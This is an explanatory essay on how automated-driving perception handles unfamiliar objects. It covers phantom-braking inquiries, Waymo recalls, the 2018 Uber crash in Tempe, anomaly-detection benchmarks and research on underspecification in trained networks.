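The best-known inquiry ended in June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars and about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the inquiry without a recall because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it stated that it had not ruled out a defect.

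Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The switch is a plausible cause, since a shadow looks like a dark object to a camera but returns no radar echo, though NHTSA did not draw that conclusion. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The decline is encouraging, but complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake. NHTSA noted that complaints had coincided with news coverage, and owners who get used to a fault may stop reporting it.

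NHTSA's three inquiries into automatic emergency braking in Honda and Daimler vehicles involve crashes and appear to be still open. In 2024 the regulator upgraded its investigation of Honda CR-Vs and Accords after counting 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. That investigation covers almost 3 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. A separate investigation, opened in January 2025, covers some 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* gives 475 reports and three alleged crashes for these models, and *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) lists the investigation as pending. In October 2025 NHTSA also upgraded its inquiry into Daimler trucks. The Brake Report's *NHTSA Expands Probe into Daimler Trucks Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025)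 gives 24 crashes, 13 injuries and one death among 347 reports.

People are more likely to report a crash than a scare, so nobody can use these figures to calculate how much harm needless braking causes. The figures do show that it can kill, and that a designer should not assume a truck's emergency braking does as little harm as a car briefly slowing down.

Honda defended its braking system in court by arguing that such a system cannot be perfect but can still help prevent rear-end crashes, according to *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*. That title overstates the result, because the jury rejected the contract claims but deadlocked on a California consumer-protection claim, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026).

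Honda is right that any system with a sensible threshold will sometimes brake for nothing, but one could use the same argument to excuse almost any number of false alarms. To assess the argument, one would have to know how many crashes the system prevented, how many it caused, and whether a better classifier could have reduced false alarms and missed obstacles at once.

### A pole, some chains and a flood

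On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. The crash report on Platform Aeronaut gives its speed as 8 mph. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company said such a collision required four conditions at once. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface. The perception system had assigned it a "low damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing near it that the car would have avoided anyway.

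Waymo did not explain how the software calculates a damage score or why the pole's score was low. The name suggests that the score estimates the damage a collision would cause, which would make it a numerical version of the third definition. If so, Waymo had a suitable concept, but the software misapplied it to one of the most rigid objects on a street. The procedure in the patent application would have kept the pole from reaching the classifier because the pole is taller than a bumper. The 2024 software evidently lacked that safeguard or did not apply it here.

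*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a commentary on the recall, raises the question of how low scores for utility poles could go undetected through peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo's other conditions suggest an answer. On most streets, a mapped road edge, a path down the middle of the road or a parked car beside the pole keeps the car away from it. The car can then pass repeated tests with the wrong score because the score doesn't affect its driving. To fix the problem, Waymo changed both the software's response to poles and the road edges on the map.

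A chain across a driveway is hard to perceive because it is thin, and a box drawn around it contains mostly air. It is also an obstacle only because of how it hangs. If someone unhooks one end and lets it drop, a car can usually drive over it. A gate likewise stops being an obstacle when it opens, though its category, mass and rigidity stay the same.

Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 because its cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions that the regulator had cited and nine more that Waymo reported, all between December 2022 and December 2024 and none with injuries. Waymo attributed them to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, but did not say how many had each cause. It had already installed improved software across the fleet by 26 December 2024, and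 said the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions.

In a similar case in November 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta slowed and moved left for a fallen utility line hanging in its lane, then hit the line at 12 mph, according to another crash report on Platform Aeronaut. The software had detected something to avoid but miscalculated either the line's position or the room the car needed, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

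The flood recall also involved a car that detected the danger. On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected "potentially untraversable" water and "proceeded at reduced speed", as Waymo put it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This was apparently the car that floodwater swept away in San Antonio, although FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* dates that incident to 21 April. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

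Slowing down is a good compromise when the object is a bird, which may leave, or a bag, which may be easier to identify up close. It is much less useful with a flood, because the water does not leave and its depth may be no easier to see from five metres than from fifty. If the software gave even a 1 per cent chance that the water was impassable, the braking rule with the values used above would have required a stop, and the loss of the car and anyone in it could far exceed 1,000 units.

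A small change in water depth can make a great difference to a car. Suppose a car weighs 2,200 kilograms and has an underside of 8 square metres. Each centimetre of water above the underside takes about 80 kilograms off the tyres, so if little water gets in, the car floats when the water is about 28 centimetres above its underside. It will lose its grip well before that.

A car could in principle calculate the depth of a pool of water on the road using maps that include the roadway's elevation, which the patent application describes. If the water is still, its surface is level with the road at the edge of the pool, so the depth at the lowest point is the mapped height of the edge minus the mapped height of that point. This fails if the water is flowing or has washed part of the road away.

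Waymo's immediate remedy was to restrict where and when its cars drive if flooding on faster roads is likely. At the time of the May filing, it was still developing a final remedy. FOX 7 Austin reports that a Waymo car blocked a lane in Austin that same month, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. Those drivers could see how far the water came up the wheels of the car in front.

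## What a trained system does with an object it has no label for

Suppose a mattress is lying in a car's lane. The car's classifier has four labels: car, pedestrian, cyclist and background, which covers the road surface, walls and anything else the car can ignore. Its training data contained no mattresses, but it still computes a raw score for each label. Its last step, called softmax, turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

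| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Share | Share if all scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Pedestrian | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Cyclist | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Background | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The classifier has only four labels, none of which is "none of these", and their probabilities must add up to one whatever the picture shows. It outputs "car" for the unfamiliar object because the other three labels fit even worse.

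If the software ignores any detection with a probability below 0.5, it discards the mattress and the car drives into it. Doubling the network's scores for the same picture raises the probability of "car" above 0.5, so the software reports a stationary car in the lane and the vehicle stops. Training tends to inflate scores this way because, once a network labels its examples correctly, enlarging all the scores reduces the loss a little further.

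At best, a share of 0.64 measures how often the network is right about familiar things. Engineers can check whether the network correctly labels about 64 per cent of the test pictures with that share. If it doesn't, they can correct the shares by dividing all the scores by a constant. But they choose the constant using pictures of cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so the correction doesn't take mattresses into account.

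### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, as inputs get stranger, the shares eventually become more uneven in a very common type of network. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input.

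Take an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. Because the regions are convex and there are only finitely many of them, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the score for label k is

score of k = α × s_k + a_k

where s_k and a_k are constants. The label with the largest slope s_k pulls further and further ahead of the others, and softmax turns its growing lead into a share that approaches one. With two labels whose slopes differ by 0.5 and whose constants are equal, the leader's share is 0.62 when α is 1, 0.993 when α is 10 and 0.99995 when α is 20. Dividing the scores by a constant only delays this.

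Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and a picture cannot be scaled up indefinitely. So they also tested networks on pictures. One network learned to sort small photographs into ten categories, so an even split would give each label a share of 0.10. Its top label had an average share of 0.95 on new photographs from those categories. The average was still 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten, and 0.83 on blurred random noise.

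### The Uber crash in Tempe

The software in Uber's test cars could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

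| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and travelling along the next lane, alternating |
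| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

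The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of objects with its label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so Herzberg appeared to be a new, stationary object. When she was labelled a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, the software assumed she would travel along the lane, but she was walking across it. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and considered them possible obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path.

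The software had a label for pedestrians, but it didn't assign a goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing either. It could still use such a person's observed speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. It never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB says in one passage that this was because there was no crosswalk. That is hard to reconcile with its own description of the software, which says the crosswalk affected the predicted goal, not the label. Elsewhere the NTSB points to the general difficulty of identifying objects, which is a more plausible explanation.

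The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act, but it did not alert her. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It calculated that hard braking could not, so it planned to slow down gradually.

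Even without the one-second pause, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. It would have begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, but within both of Uber's limits the braking would have built up too slowly. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. Recognising the danger earlier would have helped much more. When the "bicycle" label first appeared, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even within the original limits.

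The unstable labels were a failure of learning, or at least of perception, but the other failures came from engineering decisions. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have predicted her path across the road without classifying her correctly. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

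Supervision also failed. The operator spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her distraction by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators contributed. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing away from junctions. The company could therefore have anticipated a person in the road there, regardless of how its classifier labelled her.

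After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the pause. It also let the car brake hard when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unfamiliar object, since Uber's engineers had known about this scene for months. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

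### How software can detect an unfamiliar object

Adding an "other" label does not by itself teach a network what belongs there, because engineers can only supply examples of particular objects. Most research therefore uses anomaly segmentation, which gives each pixel or lidar point in a scene an anomaly score and flags those above a threshold as belonging to no known category.

The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax share, which for the mattress is 0.54. It fails when the network is confident about something unfamiliar, partly because softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores. Subtracting 10 from all four of the mattress's raw scores leaves every share unchanged, even though every label would then have a very low score.

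The energy score keeps this information. For raw scores s₁ to s₄ it is

energy = −ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + e^s₄)

and the software flags anything whose energy is too high. Suppose an ordinary car gets scores of 9, 2, 1 and 3, so that the "car" label has a share of 0.996 and the energy is −9.0. A strange object with scores of 2, −4, −5 and −3 has almost the same top share, 0.99, but its energy is −2.0. A threshold of −5 would flag the strange object and pass the car. This works only if unfamiliar objects get low raw scores, and ordinary training gives no guarantee that they will.

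Newer methods score whole regions of a picture. The network proposes perhaps a hundred regions, called masks, each with a label and a confidence, and a pixel is suspicious if no confident mask covers it. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) builds on a method that multiplies how strongly each mask covers the pixel by the confidence of its label. The anomaly score is one minus the largest of these products. If a road mask covers a pixel at 0.98 with a confidence of 0.95, the score is about 0.07. If the best match for a pixel on the mattress is a car mask with a coverage of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.75, the score is about 0.78.

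Their method also fills in the outline of the road and looks for holes in it. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, compares each hole with descriptions of 19 known categories. If one category gets a share above 0.8, the software discards the hole as a familiar object. This brings back the forced choice, since CLIP's shares also add up to one. Yan and Elger offer the option of adding vague descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road", which reduces the problem, though it is hard to know how many strange objects fit these descriptions better than "car".

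In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) tested five anomaly scores on five networks, including two that also used cameras, that label lidar points. They measured how often a point on an unknown object gets a higher anomaly score than a point on a familiar one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The simple softmax score reached 79 per cent with one network but only 26 per cent with another, which means the second network was usually more confident about the unknown objects than about the familiar ones. A mask-based score reached 90 per cent with one network and 45 per cent with another. An engineer therefore cannot choose a good score without testing it on the network in the car.

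Engineers can train a network to give low confidence scores to unfamiliar objects, instead of relying on the scores it already produces. In outlier exposure, they paste objects from unrelated photographs into street scenes and train the network to divide its probability evenly among its labels for those objects. The pasted objects stand in for the unknown ones that will appear on the road.

Hein and colleagues tested how far such training carries over, using noise as the stand-in and also training against the most misleading variations of it. The average top share fell from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise, the lowest possible with ten labels, and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers. But it stayed at 0.76 on photographs from a separate collection of a hundred other categories. The network had become unsure about only some of the things that looked like neither noise nor its training photographs. Pasted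 furniture and animals should be better stand-ins for road debris than noise is, though a network might also learn to recognise the cut-out edges.

A geometric test, such as one for height above the road, needs no categories, so a mattress is no harder to detect than a car of the same height. Small, distant objects are harder to detect. Neighbouring laser beams separated by a third of a degree are about 35 centimetres apart at 60 metres, so a 12-centimetre rock can lie between them and be missed. At that distance, an error of 0.2 degrees in the estimated slope of the road changes an object's apparent height by about 21 centimetres, which could hide the rock or make empty road look like one.

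### Measuring the detectors

Researchers usually report two figures, one of which is average precision. To calculate it, they rank all points from the highest anomaly score to the lowest. At each truly anomalous point, they calculate the precision, which is the proportion of points up to and including that one that are anomalous. They then average these values. If three points out of ten are anomalous and they rank first, second and fifth, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.6, and the average precision is 0.87.

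The other figure is the false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall. Researchers lower the threshold until the software flags 95 per cent of the anomalous points, then measure the proportion of normal points it also flags. In the example, the software must flag all three anomalous points to reach 95 per cent, and at that threshold it also flags two of the seven normal ones, a rate of 29 per cent.

The early benchmarks used cameras. For Lost and Found (2016), researchers at Daimler placed small objects on roads and filmed them, producing about 2,100 labelled frames. Its test set contains nine objects absent from the training set (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, 2025). SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has one test of 100 pictures with many kinds of unknown object and another of 327 pictures with small hazards on the road, some at night or in bad weather.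 With so few pictures, a handful of difficult ones can noticeably change a method's score.

CODA (2022) collected 1,500 scenes from existing driving datasets and tested whether ordinary object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, could find the unusual objects in them. The detectors' average recall on these objects was at most 12.8 per cent, so they missed most of them. That result applies to detectors from 2022, and much of the recent progress has been in finding unknown objects with lidar.

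*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) introduced a lidar benchmark with 72 driving sequences. Some of the anomalies occurred naturally in traffic, while others were buckets, chairs and surfboards that the researchers placed deliberately. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) quotes the first results. Two baselines that treat disagreement between predictions as a sign of an unfamiliar object did badly. One ran the same network repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off, and the other, a deep ensemble, compared several separately trained networks.

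Scores then rose quickly. *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (2026) reported an average precision of 90.03 per cent, apparently the highest published so far. The best results on DriveOSS are far lower, including those of LIDO, the method from Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto's *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026).

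| Benchmark | Method | Average precision (%) | False-positive rate at 95% recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STU validation set | Random switching-off, 2025 | 0.17 | 79.82 |
| STU validation set | Deep ensemble, 2025 | 6.94 | 37.34 |
| STU validation set | *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning*, 2026 | 90.03 | 0.08 |
| DriveOSS test set | LIDO, 2026 | 4.44 | 32.66 |
| DriveOSS test set | Mask-based score with the highest average precision, 2026 | 12.57 | 100.00 |

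Anomalous points are so rare that even the best method's false-positive rate of 0.08 per cent produces many false detections. *ReinSeg* (2026), which presents another method, reports that 87,499 of the 193,879,969 points in the STU validation set are anomalous, or about one in 2,200. At 95 per cent recall, the best method therefore flags about 83,000 anomalous points and about 155,000 normal ones, so nearly two out of three flagged points are false. It is still far better than the deep ensemble, which would flag about 72 million normal points, or about 37,000 per lidar scan compared with the best method's 80 or so.

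The method in the last row of the table has the highest average precision, yet it has to flag every normal point to reach 95 per cent recall. This is possible because average precision depends mostly on the points near the top of the ranking. The method ranked some of the anomalous points very highly, but it ranked more than 5 per cent of them below practically everything else. If those points include a whole object, the car will not detect it at any usable threshold.

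The DriveOSS results are much worse partly because STU contains only clear daytime scenes, while DriveOSS also covers night, rain and snow, and its unknown objects appear in places where no training data was recorded. The gap also reflects weaker methods, since the leading STU methods are missing from the DriveOSS tests. In addition, the STU figures are the researchers' own results on a validation set whose answers are public, which makes it easy to tune a method to it. Results on STU's 51 held-out test sequences would be more convincing.

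DriveOSS also checks what happens when a car has to act on the anomaly scores. Yan and colleagues chose a threshold on the validation scenes and kept it for the test scenes. They scored each category by dividing the number of points shared by the predicted and true groups by the number in either group. LIDO scored 1.07 per cent on unknown objects. Its average for the 19 known categories fell from 41 to 23 per cent, because it labelled many of their points as unknown. Adding cameras did not consistently help.

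### A limit on what training can teach

Better methods may narrow these gaps, but no method can learn to detect every possible kind of unknown object from known examples alone. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if, whatever the unknown objects turn out to be, a method given enough training examples can get its error arbitrarily close to the lowest that any available rule could achieve.

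The difficulty is clearest when known and unknown objects can look alike. Suppose the training data contain crumpled white bags, and the car later meets lumps of plaster that produce the same sensor readings. The most accurate answer is "bag" if the car meets ten bags for every lump, but "unknown" if it meets ten lumps for every bag. Because the training data contain no plaster, they can be identical in both cases, so an algorithm that learns only from them cannot give the most accurate answer in both.

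Detecting unknown objects can be impossible to learn even if they never look like known ones. Fang and colleagues showed that standard networks can learn it in all such cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are 256 to the power of three million possible one-megapixel colour pictures, so the guarantee has no practical use.

These worst-case results do not rule out a detector that works well on real roads, where unknown objects have much in common. Progress on STU suggests that buckets and chairs differ enough from ordinary streets for software to find many of them. However, an engineer who relies on such a detector assumes something about unknown objects that the known examples cannot establish. Methods based on geometry depend on dangerous objects standing above the road, an assumption that is often true and easy to understand.

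### Whether an unknown object is dangerous

Even a perfect detector of unknown objects would not identify which ones a car should avoid. The DriveOSS benchmark labels both foam blocks and metal barriers as anomalies. It also labels a small bin as an anomaly if it stands on or right beside the road, but not if it stands at the far side of the pavement. Yan and colleagues define anomalies as unknown obstacles that pose a potential risk, but their labels depend on category and position, neither of which measures harm.

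Familiar things can also be dangerous. Huang and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree across the road. A network may correctly label it "vegetation", a known category, so an anomaly detector is unlikely to flag it. The car must still avoid the tree because of where it is lying.

The usual reply is that a car can treat any unknown object as solid until it has evidence to the contrary. This is a better default than Uber's, which ignored unknown objects until they were in the car's path. It should also account for the object's motion, so that the car responds before a moving object reaches the lane. With this default, the car would stop for the mattress even if it had no label for it.

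False detections can cause needless braking. The best STU method reported 331 false objects in the validation set's 1,960 scans, or about one every six scans, and a lidar commonly makes ten or more scans a second. The car would brake fewer than 331 times, because many of the false objects are probably the same patch in successive scans and some may be well away from its path. Even so, a driver following close behind would not tolerate much needless braking, and how probable an object must be before braking is worthwhile also depends on that driver.

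Software can reduce false alarms by waiting until an object appears in several scans. That removes random errors, but steam from a drain or a reflection on a wet road can persist from scan to scan. The car also keeps moving during the wait. At 100 km/h, it covers about 8 metres in 0.3 seconds, and the Uber car covered nearly 19 metres during its one-second pause. Slowing gently during the wait reduces the distance covered, but this helps only if the detector finds the object far enough away.

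The default also has to apply when the classifier is confident. If the network labels the mattress "background" with a share of 0.95, a car that is cautious only around unknown objects will drive into it. Engineers can prevent this by making the car treat anything tall enough as solid, whatever its label. But then the car also stops for every inflated paper bag. If they make an exception for objects labeled "bag", the car will also drive over anything it wrongly labels as a bag.

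## Why training does not single out the intended concept

Engineers would not need a height rule with exceptions for bags if the network learned the intended concept, "hitting this would do harm", from its examples. But even millions of correctly labelled examples do not guarantee that it will learn that concept, for the following reasons.

1. Training selects a rule for its score on the data.
2. Many different rules score equally well.
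3. Which of them training produces depends on chance and on inductive bias, which is whatever in the architecture and training method favours one fitting rule over another. The designers' intention acts only through the data, the labels and the design.
4. In use, the system meets some cases on which these rules disagree.

So the system may act on an unintended rule while passing every test that engineers gave it.

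The argument doesn't show that the learned rule is wrong or how often it will fail. It assumes that the tests resemble the training data, as an ordinary held-out test set does. Testing on cases where the rules disagree could expose the unintended one.

### Two rules that fit the same six objects

Suppose engineers train a classifier on six kinds of object, and later the car meets three more.

| Object | Engineers' label | "Taller than 15 cm" | "Hitting it would do harm" |
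|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| Pedestrian | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| Barrier | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| Leaf | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Painted line | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Manhole cover | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Inflated bag | None | Avoid | Ignore |
| Brick lying flat | None | Ignore | Avoid |
| Broken glass | None | Ignore | Avoid |

Both rules make no errors on the six labelled kinds and would still score 100 per cent on thousands of new pictures of those kinds. On the road, a car that had learned the height rule would brake for the bag and drive over the brick and the glass.

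The six labels exclude some rules. For example, "heavier than 20 kilograms" fails because a cast-iron manhole cover weighs more than that. If a rule is a choice of "avoid" or "ignore" for each of the nine kinds, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible rules. The six labels leave 2³ = 8 of them, one for each way of treating the bag, the brick and the glass. The number halves each time engineers label another kind, but 30 unlabelled kinds would still leave 2³⁰ rules, more than a billion.

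Most of those billion rules are arbitrary lists that training is unlikely to produce. Height and harm are both serious candidates, and height has the advantage that lidar measures it directly.

### Which added examples would separate them

Only an example on which the two rules disagree can distinguish them, and even that example may fit another height rule. Suppose the shortest object labelled "avoid" is an 80-centimetre barrier and the tallest labelled "ignore" is a curled leaf 3 centimetres high. Any height threshold between the two fits the original data. The table shows what happens when engineers add one more kind of correctly labelled object.

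| Added example | Correct label | "Taller than 15 cm" | Height thresholds that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry, 4 m | Avoid | Still fits | 3 to 80 cm |
| Shadow, 0 cm | Ignore | Still fits | 3 to 80 cm |
| Brick standing on end, 21 cm | Avoid | Still fits | 3 to 21 cm |
| Inflated bag, 40 cm | Ignore | Excluded | 40 to 80 cm |
| Brick lying flat, 6 cm | Avoid | Excluded | 3 to 6 cm |
| Broken glass, 2 cm | Avoid | Excluded | None |

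If the engineers add only the bag, the classifier may learn "taller than 60 cm", which classifies bags correctly but would let the vehicle drive over a fallen toolbox. Adding both the bag and the flat brick excludes every height rule, and so does adding the glass alone.

But other rules still fit all nine objects. One is to avoid everything except what looks like a leaf, a bag, a painted line or a manhole cover. A vehicle following this rule would drive into a bag full of wet sand. To exclude the rule, the engineers would need a picture of a visibly full bag. They have to think of the rival rule first, or happen to record a case that exposes it.

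### What decides between rules that fit

Training does not always select a rule by its score alone. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, which favours some rules over others with the same score. This could help single out the intended concept if the penalty favours simple rules and the intended concept is the simple one.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested what determines which rule a network learns when the candidate rules are known. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Under one rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The other rule also requires the brackets to nest properly, so that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Each of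 the million training strings satisfied both rules or neither, so both rules fit the data equally well. The final test used 1,000 strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest properly.

All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. On the strings that separate the rules, most networks followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. Weight decay pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting, but those with two layers towards nesting. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a preference for simplicity will produce the intended rule, because the simplest rule for a network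 depends on how the network is built.

A third, smaller group judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. These networks cannot have used that rule on familiar strings, where it would have been right only 75 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar inputs. If so, a network can have a rule that has no detectable effect in ordinary tests but determines its output on an edge case.

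Engineers can examine a network's internal activity as well as test its outputs. Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar strings from its internal activity on familiar ones. This check is promising, but they knew both rules in advance and could look for signs of nesting. Nobody has a list of the rules a network might learn for objects on a road. Some of the internal patterns that predicted nesting also worked against it, so even a reliable sign may not explain how the network reaches its answer.

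### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Bracket strings are artificial, but there is also evidence from ordinary image classifiers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues presented the best-known evidence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), later published in a peer-reviewed journal (2022). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data.

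One experiment compared 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in random seed. Their accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the pictures, their accuracy averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, roughly twenty times as large. An engineer could not have used the ordinary test to predict which copies would cope better with pixelation.

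The copies also differed in which pictures they got wrong. A typical pair disagreed on the labels of 16 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51 per cent of pictures in ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. Thirty larger networks from the BiT family showed the same pattern.

Most of the fall from 76 to 20 per cent occurred in all 50 copies, because pixelated pictures differ from the training pictures. D'Amour and colleagues treat such a mismatch as a separate kind of failure from underspecification. Only the differences between copies are evidence that the training data did not determine which rule a copy would learn. All the copies did badly, so none had learned the intended concept.

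Jordan (2023) showed in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that much of the spread between training runs is noise. A finite test set happens to suit some networks better than others, and a seed that scores above average on one half of the test pictures does no better than average on the other half. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18, and estimated how much their accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of pictures. The standard deviation was 0.034 points for ordinary ImageNet pictures and 0.257 points, more than seven times as large, for sketches of the same categories.

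This makes the contrast sharper, because networks that are practically identical in accuracy on familiar data still separate on unfamiliar data. But the separation is small for sketches. One would need about 50 runs to find two that differ by a full point. Pixelation has a much larger effect, and noise cannot explain it. If errors on different pictures were independent, a test of 50,000 pictures would give a standard deviation of at most

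√(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0018

or 0.18 points, against the 2.4 that D'Amour and colleagues found.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the result to other measures. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on several datasets and kept those within a small margin of the best. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, at least two of the networks in a pool disagreed on up to about half of the test pictures. This share is high partly because it includes pictures on which only one network in a hundred differed from the rest. A typical pair disagreed less often. The networks were about 86 per cent accurate, so two typical networks must both be right on at least 72 per cent of the pictures and can disagree on at most 28 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing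 pictures, the share with any disagreement was usually below 20 per cent.

Seeds can differ far more on a property that the ordinary test does not measure. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined how often one can prove that no small change to an input would alter a network's answer. Across ten seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8 per cent, and the best and worst seeds differed by 83 per cent. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers should allow for differences between seeds before claiming that one model beats another.

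There is similar evidence from driving. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained the same simulated driver twelve times with different seeds and found that its success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42 per cent. That result is weak evidence about the reliability of current models, but *PRISM* (2026) also reports marked variation in collision rates between repeated runs of a recent kind of planner. It shows only two runs of each version. It also notes that researchers commonly publish a single result without saying how they selected it.

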